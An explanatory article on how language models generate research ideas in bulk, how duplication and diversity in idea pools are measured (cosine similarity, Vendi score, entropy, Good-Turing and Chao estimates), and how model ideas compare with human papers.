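# Duplicate and clustered research ideas from language models sampled at scale, and whether wider idea pools lead to better choices

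## How research ideas are generated in bulk and how their variety is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can propose research ideas, including the question, the method and a plan for the experiment. Researchers use them this way for brainstorming, and several groups have built systems in which a model proposes an idea, runs the experiment and drafts the paper. Because models are cheap to run, such a system can write thousands of ideas on one topic, but many of them are the same idea in different words. Whether this repetition matters, and whether a more varied collection would lead to a better project, depends partly on how these systems work and partly on how researchers measure variety.

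### From a topic to a shortlist

Usually, a model generates many ideas, a program removes near-duplicates, and a ranker (a model or person) orders the rest by expected quality and picks the best. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) details a version built to compare a model's ideas with those of human experts in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text and speech.

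Si and colleagues' system starts from a topic of about one line, such as prompting methods that reduce factual errors. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, collects up to 120 papers and scores each on its relevance, whether it reports computational experiments, and how likely it is to inspire a new project. Half of the prompts then include the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the twenty with the highest scores. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, call such a group of papers a literature set. Si and colleagues hope that mixing prompts with and without a literature set will produce more varied ideas.

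Next the model writes seed ideas, which are short first statements of a research idea. Each seed here has a title, a problem, existing methods, a motivation, a proposed method and an experiment plan, in a couple of hundred words. Short seeds let the same amount of text cover more ideas. The prompt also contains six worked examples and the titles of the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas. Si and colleagues asked for 4,000 seeds on each topic. All the seeds generated for one topic make up its idea pool.

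A program then compares the seeds and drops any that closely resembles an earlier one. The model expands each remaining seed into a full proposal, with a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan, and discards proposals that match an existing paper or that an ordinary university lab could not carry out. Finally, a ranker compares two proposals at a time and picks the better one, over five rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar scores. Each win earns a point, for a final score between 0 and 5, and the top scorers form the shortlist. Ranking the seeds first and expanding only the winners would take less computation, but the ranker would then be judging short seeds rather than full proposals.

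### Why anyone wants thousands

Si and colleagues expect only a small fraction of the ideas to be good, so they generate many to find those few. If, for example, one idea in a thousand is excellent and the draws are independent, the chance that a pool of n ideas contains at least one excellent idea is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is about 10% for 100 ideas and about 98% for 4,000.

The argument works only if the drafts contain different ideas and the ranker can identify the excellent one. If the 4,000 drafts are really a hundred ideas, each reworded forty times, the chance falls back to 10%. A ranker that chose at random would pick an average idea from a pool of any size.

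Some variation arises because a model writes by drawing one word or piece of a word at a time from a list of probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often, while lowering it makes the model nearly always choose the likeliest word. Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied text, but Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) note in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* that doing so often lowers quality.

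### Quality, novelty and diversity

Suppose that nobody has published the idea of having a chatbot switch into another language wherever it is unsure of a fact, and a model proposes ten projects based on it. One has the chatbot use French for doubtful sentences, and another uses Spanish. A third gives the method a grand name, a fourth restricts it to medical questions, and the other six change the language or the name again. All ten are novel compared with the published literature, but they are versions of the same idea, so they don't give a lab a meaningful choice of projects.

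Novelty is how much an idea differs from existing work, and diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. Quality is separate from both. The French-speaking chatbot, for example, may be new but useless. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) defines creativity as novelty together with value, and a reviewer can judge both one idea at a time. Diversity can only be judged by comparing ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) studies whole collections of ideas because a model whose ideas look reasonable individually may keep finding the same kind of gap and filling it with the same kind of method.

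### Turning ideas into numbers

A pool of 4,000 ideas contains almost eight million pairs, too many to check for repeats by eye. Instead, an embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model that Si and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text.

Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, because the arrows are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because the arrows point the same way and their lengths do not affect the similarity. Cosine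 distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Most measures of diversity are calculated from these numbers and share their faults. An embedding reflects wording and format as well as substance. In a test on solutions to mathematics problems, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found cosine distance the weakest of three distance measures at distinguishing pairs of solutions that took different approaches from pairs that took the same one. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, try to limit the problem by putting every proposal into the same four-part format, so that differences in layout are not counted as differences in ideas. Two proposals that describe the same method in different vocabularies can still be counted as different.

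### Four measures on two toy pools

Take two invented pools of four ideas each, on getting a language model to state how sure it is of an answer.

The copied pool contains four ideas, three of which are the same idea in different words: rewording the question and counting how often the answers match, paraphrasing the question and treating agreement as confidence, and checking whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes. The fourth is an unrelated study of how courtroom interpreters convey a witness's doubt. Suppose the three versions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the fourth idea.

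The spread pool contains four different ideas: the rewording idea again, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to flag wrong answers, a second model that argues against each answer, and retraining with a penalty for confident mistakes. Since all four are about the same topic, this example assumes that every pair has a similarity of 0.6.

| Measure | Copied pool | Spread pool |
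|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate share (threshold 0.8) | 50% | 0% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Normalized entropy (four categories) | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Any reader would call the spread pool more diverse. Three of the measures agree, and mean pairwise distance, a very common choice, does not.

The **near-duplicate share** is the fraction of ideas in a pool whose similarity to any earlier idea exceeds a set threshold. In the copied pool, the second and third rewordings both resemble the first, so two of the four ideas are near-duplicates. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.95 the copied pool has no near-duplicates, and at 0.5 three of the four ideas in the spread pool are near-duplicates. Si and colleagues chose 0.8 after looking at examples, and two of the pairs they print fall close to either side of it. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition"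 and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both break a question into nested parts and collect a confidence estimate at each level. Their similarity is 0.81, so one is removed. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask the model to entertain several answers or readings at once and derive its uncertainty from how much they differ. Their similarity is 0.77, so both are kept. The share also tends to rise as a pool grows, because the program checks each new idea against more earlier ones, so shares from pools of different sizes are hard to compare.

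**Mean pairwise distance** is the average cosine distance over all pairs of ideas. Each four-idea pool has six pairs. In the copied pool, three pairs lie 0.1 apart and three lie 1.0 apart, which averages to 0.55. In the spread pool, all six lie 0.4 apart. The copied pool scores higher only because of its one unrelated idea; without it, the three rewordings would average 0.1. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) give a more extreme example in *Measuring Diversity*. For sixteen points in a square, the average distance is greatest when four points are stacked in each corner and the middle is empty. That arrangement scores 0.91, against 0.71 for one that looks more diverse.

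Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested mean distance and 20 other measures on data whose diversity they controlled, and they advise against using mean distance at all. That advice may be too sweeping for idea pools, because they tested it on Wikipedia sentences rather than research proposals, and it did better with some embedding models than with others. Still, a result that rests on mean distance alone deserves some suspicion. Ibrahim and colleagues also report a simple check, the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour, which is correctly lower for the copied pool (0.33) than for the spread one (0.40).

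**Vendi score.** *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a forest, which is low if most of the trees are oaks. The calculation starts with a square grid of the similarities between every pair of ideas, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides each entry by n, the number of ideas. The eigenvalues (λ) of the resulting grid give the weight of each independent direction in which the ideas vary. They add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It ranges from 1, when all the ideas are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

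For the copied pool, the eigenvalues are 0.70, 0.25, 0.025 and 0.025. The first corresponds to the idea shared by the rewordings, the second to the unrelated idea, and the last two to differences in wording. The score of 2.18 matches the intuition that the pool holds about two ideas. For the spread pool, the eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 2.56. This is well below four because the ideas share a topic, which makes their embeddings similar. A Vendi score therefore counts ideas only relative to a particular embedding model, and it makes little sense to compare scores across embedding models.

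The score also gives little weight to rare ideas. Ninety copies of one idea and ten of an unrelated one count as about 1.4 effective ideas, which is a drawback if the rare idea is the valuable one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. The score can fall even when items become less alike. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

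**Normalized entropy** measures how evenly ideas are spread across categories, after somebody has sorted them. It equals −Σ p log p divided by log K, where p is the share of ideas in each category and K is the number of categories. It is 0 when every idea falls in one category and 1 when all the categories are equally full. Suppose the categories are "asking again", "looking inside the model", "retraining it", and "bringing in outside help". The spread pool has one idea in each and scores 1. The copied pool has three ideas under "asking again" and one under "bringing in outside help", and scores 0.41.

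The categories can come from a clustering program, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' work, or from a list of labels. Chen, Zhao and Cohan use a model to assign labels from a list of seven kinds of research opportunity and seven kinds of method. Labels avoid some of the problems with embeddings because they can identify the kind of method an idea uses regardless of its wording. But the measure ignores differences within a category, so three different ways of asking again would also score 0.41. The score also depends on which categories are listed. Adding three empty categories to the toy example lowers the spread pool's score from 1 to 0.71.

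No formula removes all of these problems. Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three modest requirements. The score should rise whenever ideas move apart, replacing a duplicate with a non-duplicate should always raise the score, and small changes in distance should cause only small changes in the score. None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical. The common compromise is to report two measures with different weaknesses. For example, Chen, Tong and colleagues use the Vendi score for the number of distinct groups of ideas and mean distance for how far apart the ideas are.

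The four measures also don't account for the quality of the ideas. Four cake recipes with nothing in common would have a mean distance near 1 and a Vendi score near 4, far higher than either toy pool. Because the Vendi score ignores quality, Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a separate measure of quality.

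## Counting repeated ideas in large samples

In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, a language model wrote 4,000 research ideas on one topic, and only about 200 were not near-duplicates. Papers on research ideas from language models still quote this result, including *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The experiment is better known for finding that experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than human ones.

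### The 4,000-idea experiment

Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, to generate 4,000 seed ideas on each of seven topics, or 28,000 in all. The topics were all about better ways of prompting a language model: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty.

At the similarity threshold of 0.8, only about 5% of the 4,000 seeds were distinct. Each batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off, so another 4,000 seeds would have added little. This badly weakens the case for generating ideas in bulk. In the earlier example, where one idea in a thousand is excellent, the chance of getting at least one excellent idea falls from 98% with 4,000 independent ideas to 18% with 200.

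The total levelled off even though every prompt listed the earlier titles to avoid and half of the prompts also included a literature set. The two measures together were not enough to prevent this, though the curve doesn't show how much either one helped. A list of titles is a weak safeguard because a model can follow the instruction by giving an old idea a new name.

### Why new ideas run out

Suppose a model can produce a fixed set of ideas and produces idea i with probability pᵢ on each draw. The chance that idea i has not appeared after n draws is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct ideas is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all ideas.

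If a model has 200 equally likely ideas, each pᵢ is 0.005. After 200 draws, it will have produced about 127 of them, because many draws repeat an earlier idea. After 1,000 draws, it will have produced about 199, and the next 3,000 draws will add roughly one more.

Real models produce some ideas more often than others. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, asked GPT-4 for products that college students might buy. In a subset of about 1,200 of its ideas, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each came up 30 times. To see how this unevenness changes the curve, suppose that 20 of the 200 ideas share 80% of the probability and the other 180 share the remaining 20%.

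| Draws | Distinct ideas, equal odds | Chance the next is new | Distinct ideas, unequal odds | Chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 37% | 56 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.7% | 141 | 6.6% |
| 4,000 | 200 | almost 0 | 198 | 0.2% |

With unequal odds, the curve flattens much earlier but keeps rising for much longer. After 1,000 draws, more than nine in ten new drafts are repeats, yet 59 ideas have not appeared. A flat curve therefore means that more of the same sampling will add few new ideas per draft, but the model may still be able to produce others, possibly including the best one.

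### Estimating the ideas that have not appeared

Nobody can observe the probabilities directly, but repeats give some information about them. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next idea is new by dividing the number of ideas that have appeared exactly once by the number of draws. If 66 ideas appeared exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 6.6%.

This works because a randomly chosen draw from the sample can be treated as if it came last. It would have been new only if its idea appears nowhere else in the sample, and the share of such draws is the number of ideas that appear once divided by the sample size. The statistician I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and gave Alan Turing most of the credit. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had his own simple justification, but Good later forgot the details and it is now lost.

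The estimate doesn't require the ideas to be equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested it on simulated draws from one even and one very uneven distribution, and the estimate stayed close to the true chance in both. In the table's unequal case, the expected number of ideas drawn exactly once in 1,000 draws is 66, which gives the correct 6.6%.

The formula also limits the chance that the next seed from Si and colleagues' system would be new. If the pool holds 200 distinct ideas, at most 200 can have appeared only once, so the chance is at most 200/4,000, or 5%. The true figure was probably well below that, because the 3,800 near-duplicates must have repeated some of those 200 ideas.

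The Good-Toulmin estimate predicts how many new ideas a further batch will contain. It works well for a batch up to the size of the original sample but can become unstable beyond that (*Rarity of Singletons Matters*, 2026). The Chao estimate gives a minimum for the total number of ideas. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of distinct ideas seen so far, where f₁ is the number of ideas that appeared once and f₂ the number that appeared twice. In the unequal case after 1,000 draws, f₁ is about 66 and f₂ about 37, so the formula adds 59 to the 141 ideas already seen, giving the correct total of 200. The estimate usually won't match the true total this closely, but it does here because all the rare ideas are equally rare.

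In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied the Chao estimate to short pieces of prompt text, some from language models, to judge how many useful ones they had missed. They point out that the estimate covers only what their own sampling process has yet to draw. Similarly, an estimate for ideas drawn from one model with one prompt is of little use for judging how many another model or prompt would produce. They also warn that their draws are not fully independent, because each source supplies its items in a batch. That problem is worse for Si and colleagues' seeds, because every prompt contained the titles of earlier seeds.

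### How many ideas do people have?

Ecologists use this kind of reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) used this method, called capture-recapture, to count human ideas.

Kornish and Ulrich collected five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, from students in innovation courses. The students worked alone and typically contributed about five ideas each. Comparing every pair would have taken about 200,000 judgements, so Kornish and Ulrich gave raters lists of about 80 ideas and asked them to group those that were "identical or essentially identical". Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them together.

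Their basic model assumes that all ideas are equally likely. If there are T ideas in total, n draws yield about T(1 − e^(−n/T)) distinct ones, so one can solve for T given the numbers of draws and distinct ideas. The table shows the results, along with estimates from the same formula for Kornish and Ulrich's counts at a looser threshold of half the raters.

| Set of student ideas | Ideas | Distinct (70% of raters) | Estimated total | Distinct (50% of raters) | Estimated total |
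|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 191 | about 580 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 216 | about 850 |
| New products I | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 252 | about 1,010 |
| New products II | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 231 | about 640 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 216 | about 400 |

People working separately repeated each other surprisingly little. Even on the narrowest topic, classroom technologies, 87% of the ideas were distinct at the stricter threshold. But the estimated totals depend heavily on the threshold, and lowering it from 70% to 50% of the raters cuts them by half or more.

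Coarser definitions shrink the total much further. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the classroom ideas by the need they addressed and by broad category. Allowing for unequal odds, they estimated 1,192 strictly different ideas, 116 needs and 69 categories. Each is a reasonable count of the ideas at a different level of detail.

The assumption of equal odds seems harmless in the student data, because dropping it raised the estimates by no more than about 10%. It may not be harmless for language models. Nearly all the student ideas appeared only once, so the sample contained little evidence that some ideas were more likely than others. In the unequal example above, 1,000 draws produce 141 distinct ideas, and the equal-odds formula would give an estimate of only 141 ideas in total, missing the other 59.

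### Product ideas from GPT-4

Meincke and colleagues applied the same formula to ideas from GPT-4. In each run, the model wrote about 1,200 product ideas in one long session with all the earlier ideas in view. They used the same similarity threshold as Si and colleagues, 0.8, but only 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and they estimated that the model could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas in total. A prompt that made the model work in steps raised the estimate to about 4,700. With a total of 3,700, a run of 4,000 ideas should contain about 2,400 distinct ones, twelve times as many as Si and colleagues found.

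Part of the gap may be real, since there are probably more things to sell to students than ways of prompting a model to state its uncertainty. The measurements also differ. Meincke and colleagues used a different embedding model, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and their ideas were paragraphs of 40 to 80 words rather than seeds with six labelled parts. They warn that changing the embedding model can change the results dramatically.

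With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the program can count near-duplicates as separate ideas. Meincke and colleagues give the example of a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, both portable and meant for long hours in class. They describe the two as "almost identical", but the similarity is 0.74, so the program counts them as two ideas. Two clothing repair kits have a similarity of 0.82 and count as one.

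Estimates of the total number of ideas can't be compared if they define a repeat differently. Two of Kornish and Ulrich's student sets answered almost the same brief, a physical product for college students at under $50. Their estimated totals were about 2,100, lower than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4's pools were less diverse by average similarity. This is more likely because a human rater would have counted the two seat cushions as one idea than because GPT-4 has more product ideas than the students.

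### Does a larger pool reach more of the human ideas?

Coverage of human ideas is another measure of what a larger pool adds. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) took 200 human product ideas and found the closest idea to each in a pool from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They then enlarged the pool in steps from 100 ideas to 1,000.

The average distance from a human idea to its closest match fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of a plateau. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that generating a large, cheap pool of ideas is a workable strategy, but that it may still fail to match some human ideas.

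This result is compatible with the plateau in the 2024 experiment. The product study stopped at 1,000 ideas, a quarter of the number that Si and colleagues generated per topic. Its measure also can't get worse as the pool grows, because adding an idea either shortens the distance to the closest match or leaves it unchanged. Even a reworded idea has a slightly different embedding, so the average distance could keep falling slowly for some time after the model had stopped producing anything new.

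The improvement is also modest. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52. Using the same encoder, Meincke and colleagues give an example of two ideas that score 0.55, a wristband that charges a phone and a belt with storage pockets, and label them "not too similar". So the typical human idea had no close match even among 1,000 model ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues describe the coverage as approaching the human level, which seems generous.

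### Is the figure of 200 an artefact?

The most serious objection to the 2024 count is that seeds on the same topic and in the same format may resemble each other even when their ideas differ. A small error of this kind would greatly distort the count, because the program compares the last seed with 3,999 others and removes it if even one matches.

Suppose that all 4,000 seeds were truly different, but one pair in 200 crossed the threshold by accident. If these false matches occurred at random, a seed with k earlier seeds before it would survive with probability 0.995ᵏ. Summing these probabilities gives an expected 200 survivors. The share of new ideas would fall from batch to batch and the total would level off. A model with only 200 equally likely ideas would produce the same expected curve, so the two cases can't be told apart by the curve's shape.

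Accidental matches can be far more common on general prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper in which Jiang and colleagues argued that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues also treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of only about 0.11.

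Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this with a harder comparison between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the idea in each answer. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 32% with clustering and 20% with labeling. Much of the apparent repetition therefore came from answering the same question, but some convergence remained, since the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

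These rates can't apply directly to the research ideas. If a fifth of all pairs of different seeds had matched by accident, only about five seeds per topic would have survived, not 200. Si and colleagues used a different embedding model, which evidently gives lower scores to this kind of text. Still, an accidental match rate of only 0.5% would produce their whole result, and they do not report an error rate for their threshold.

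The seeds share a lot of boilerplate. Si and colleagues print six from the uncertainty topic, and in four of them the stated problem is that existing estimates "fail to capture" some aspect of uncertainty. Each seed has a paragraph on existing methods and another on experiments, and these vary much less than the proposed method does. An embedding of the whole seed combines these repetitive parts with the proposed method.

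Terwiesch and colleagues had all the human and model ideas rephrased, then measured the similarities again. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in diversity between people and GPT-4 remained, which is good evidence that most of it came from the substance of the ideas and not their style. This doesn't show whether the same is true of the 4,000 seeds, because the study measured average similarity among short product ideas and not the number of pairs above a threshold.

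The program's counting method can also make the total too low. It compares each seed with all earlier seeds, including those it has already rejected. Suppose the second seed resembles the first, the third resembles the second, and so on. The tenth may have nothing to do with the first, but the program still rejects it. Kornish and Ulrich found such chains among the student products, where a series of matches linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. They avoided the problem by counting a group of ideas as one only if every pair in it matched. Si and colleagues' rule can never give a higher count than Kornish and Ulrich's, and it could give a much lower count in a crowded pool of 4,000 seeds.

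Some evidence points the other way. Of the pairs described earlier, the two "fractal" seeds are the same idea, and the two "quantum superposition" seeds, which both survive, arguably are too. In a third pair, at 0.70, one seed has the model repeatedly narrow or widen a confidence interval, while the other has it pause at checkpoints and restate its confidence. A strict reader might also call those variations on one theme. If such pairs are typical, the threshold misses some repeats and also flags distinct ideas as repeats.

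The three printed pairs also look more varied than the headline figure implies. Si and colleagues describe them as randomly sampled seeds, each shown with its closest neighbour. If 95% of seeds had an earlier neighbour above 0.8, the chance that two out of three would have no neighbour above that level is less than 1%. Perhaps the uncertainty topic had far fewer repeats than the others, or the search for neighbours covered only part of the pool.

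The model clearly repeated itself a great deal, since only 200 of the 4,000 seeds passed the filter. But that count depends on the particular filter used, and an expert could find several times as many different ideas, or somewhat fewer. A blind reading of a few hundred rejected seeds, each next to the earlier seed that caused its rejection, would narrow this range considerably.

### Counts from newer models

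Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and newer models vary in how much they repeat themselves. Even among the models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, released between 2023 and early 2025, diversity varied widely and did not rise steadily with release date. Redundancy persists, however. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (July 2026) describes the raw pool in its experiments as "broad but redundant".

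*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) counts repeated ideas without a similarity threshold. It represents each research idea as a combination of three components from a fixed list of 273, so two ideas are the same only if all three components match. The list allows about 3.4 million combinations, and 300 random picks would almost never repeat one. In 300 separate requests, Claude Opus 4.7 produced only 190 distinct combinations. By Kornish and Ulrich's formula, a model choosing evenly among about 300 combinations would be expected to produce that many. If the model produces some combinations more often than others, the number it chooses from is higher than this estimate.

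This task differs from writing 4,000 full seeds. The model picked from a list in separate requests and could not see its earlier answers, whereas Si and colleagues showed their model the titles of all its earlier ideas. But the repeats are exact, so neither a shared template nor an embedding model that overstates similarity can explain them.

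## Comparing model ideas with the papers human researchers wrote

Counting repeats shows how often a model returns to the same idea, but not whether researchers would have more varied ideas on the same topic. In 2026, several groups compared model ideas with published papers, and most found that the model ideas were less varied. The size of the difference depends on the measure, and on whether it is fair to compare one model with a whole literature.

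### Ideas from the same starting papers

Chen, Zhao and Cohan began with 11,683 human papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and listed the earlier papers that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea to compare with the human one.

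A model then labelled every idea by its opportunity pattern and its method paradigm. The opportunity pattern is the reason a study is needed: a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The method paradigm is what the study does about it: combine separate lines of work, extend a method to new conditions, make it more reliable, derive a theory, measure something systematically, build a tool, or search for a better solution.

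Models relied far more than people did on a kind of motivation that Chen and colleagues call a bridge and a kind of method they call synthesis. Suppose the starting papers are all about getting a language model to state how sure it is. One researcher notices that some of the papers compare repeated answers while others examine the model's internal activity, and proposes a framework that joins the two. That motivation is a bridge, and the method is synthesis. Another researcher notices that the estimates break down on medical questions and designs a correction. In that case the motivation is a risk of failure, and the method makes an existing technique more reliable.

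| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge motivations | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Synthesis methods | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Normalized entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

The entropy figures are easier to interpret as numbers of equally common categories. The human figure for motivations, 0.926, corresponds to about six of the seven categories, and the models' figures correspond to between 2.9 and 4.4. For methods, the human figure again corresponds to about six categories, and the models' figures to between 4.1 and 5.5. The models' reasons for doing a study therefore vary less than the methods they propose. Bridges and missing explanations together made up 78% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's motivations, and shortages of resources made up less than 2%.

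Chen and colleagues also compared the main verbs in the human ideas and those of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after having a model reduce each idea to one sentence without its technical details. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. People more often changed one particular part of an existing method. "Replace" accounted for 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of model ideas, and "decouple" for 2.3% and 0.2%.

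Tang and Yang (2026) give a good example of integration in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They prompted a model with five papers about learning from graphs, which are networks of linked items. Four of the papers covered, in turn, random walks on a graph, a method called polynomial attention, classic graph networks, and predicting a matrix of relations between labels. One of the resulting ideas, "PolyWalk-LR", combines methods from all four, including the message passing used in classic graph networks.

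Ideas with bridge motivations can still be well written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers on naming a precise obstacle and avoiding generic phrasing, although nearly half of its motivations were bridges.

Different models also arrive at similar ideas. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started from the same papers, their ideas had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. Their ideas were less similar to the human ideas, at 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and 0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of the difference may come from style, since another model had extracted and rewritten the human ideas.

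### How much of the gap comes from the set-up?

The prompt's references to synthesis explain little of the high share of bridges. The prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". When Chen and colleagues used more neutral wording, the share fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts made the share higher still.

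The task itself may matter more. Even the neutral prompt gives a model several papers and asks for a single idea based on them, which encourages it to combine them. The human authors may instead have started from a failed experiment or a remark at a conference. The extraction step also makes the human ideas look less like combinations, because it asked for each paper's "departure from prior work". Chen and colleagues did not test how much these differences in the task contribute.

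The labels are less certain than the reported agreement suggests. Two of the researchers checked the labelling model on 150 papers, and their agreement with it, measured by kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. But they saw the model's labels before judging them and had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories, both of which tend to raise agreement. Still, mislabelling would have to be very one-sided to turn 12% into 47%.

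The gap was also larger in machine learning than in *Nature Communications*. In machine learning, bridges made up 14% of human motivations and 59% to 82% of the models', compared with 10% and 24% to 54% in *Nature Communications*. Synthesis methods made up 7% of human ideas and 36% to 60% of model ideas in machine learning, compared with 3% and 9% to 20% in *Nature Communications*. Most experiments on research ideas from models use machine learning topics, so they may overstate the gap in the natural sciences.

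### A wider survey of fields

Tang and Yang's experiment covers 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer, supply chains and partial differential equations, across 12 fields. They drew 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. Five systems generated research ideas from these sets. One used a single prompt, and the other four were agent frameworks, which take a model through several steps, such as searching the literature, criticising its own draft or running a tournament between rival hypotheses. The systems produced 219,655 usable ideas using five language models.

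A model rewrote every idea and every human paper in the same format, and Tang and Yang embedded only the research question and the method from each. This reduces the effect of layout and style. Model ideas scored lower than human papers on all four of Tang and Yang's measures.

| | Model ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
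| Coverage of the next year's most common keywords | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Impact proxy | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Breadth is mean pairwise distance, which a few outliers can inflate. Tang and Yang repeated the comparison using the average distance from each idea to the centre of its group, and again found the human papers more spread out. This second measure adds little independent evidence, because in a large group of embeddings of equal length, the average similarity between pairs is the square of the average similarity to the centre. A pairwise distance of 0.599 therefore implies a distance to the centre of about 0.37, close to the 0.362 they report.

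The human papers in the breadth comparison were the same papers the model started from. An idea based on five papers will often fall between them, and such ideas are less spread out than the papers, so some narrowing would appear even if the model had no tendency to repeat certain ideas. Later papers by people who had read the same work would have made a fairer comparison. The breadth gap is also only 7.5%, and in mathematics the model ideas were slightly broader than the human papers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

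To measure distance, Tang and Yang did use later papers, those that cited at least one of the five starting papers. This has the opposite problem. Scientists often cite a paper for a dataset or a passing remark, so a citing paper may be about something quite different. The models were given all five papers, and the single prompt asked for an idea "grounded in the literature above". Ideas from that prompt stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. Agent Laboratory, a framework in which a simulated postdoc and PhD student discuss a plan, reached 0.382, close to the human 0.410. The distance evidently depends a good deal on the instructions.

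### Old questions and new methods

Tang and Yang also checked whether each idea's research question and methods already appeared in the five papers it started from. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

The 10.5% share of ideas with a new question is uncertain, because three language models that judged the question labels independently did not all agree on 26% of them. Tang and Yang also give no equivalent figures for human papers. Most scientists work on problems that somebody else has already raised, so a low share of new questions may be normal.

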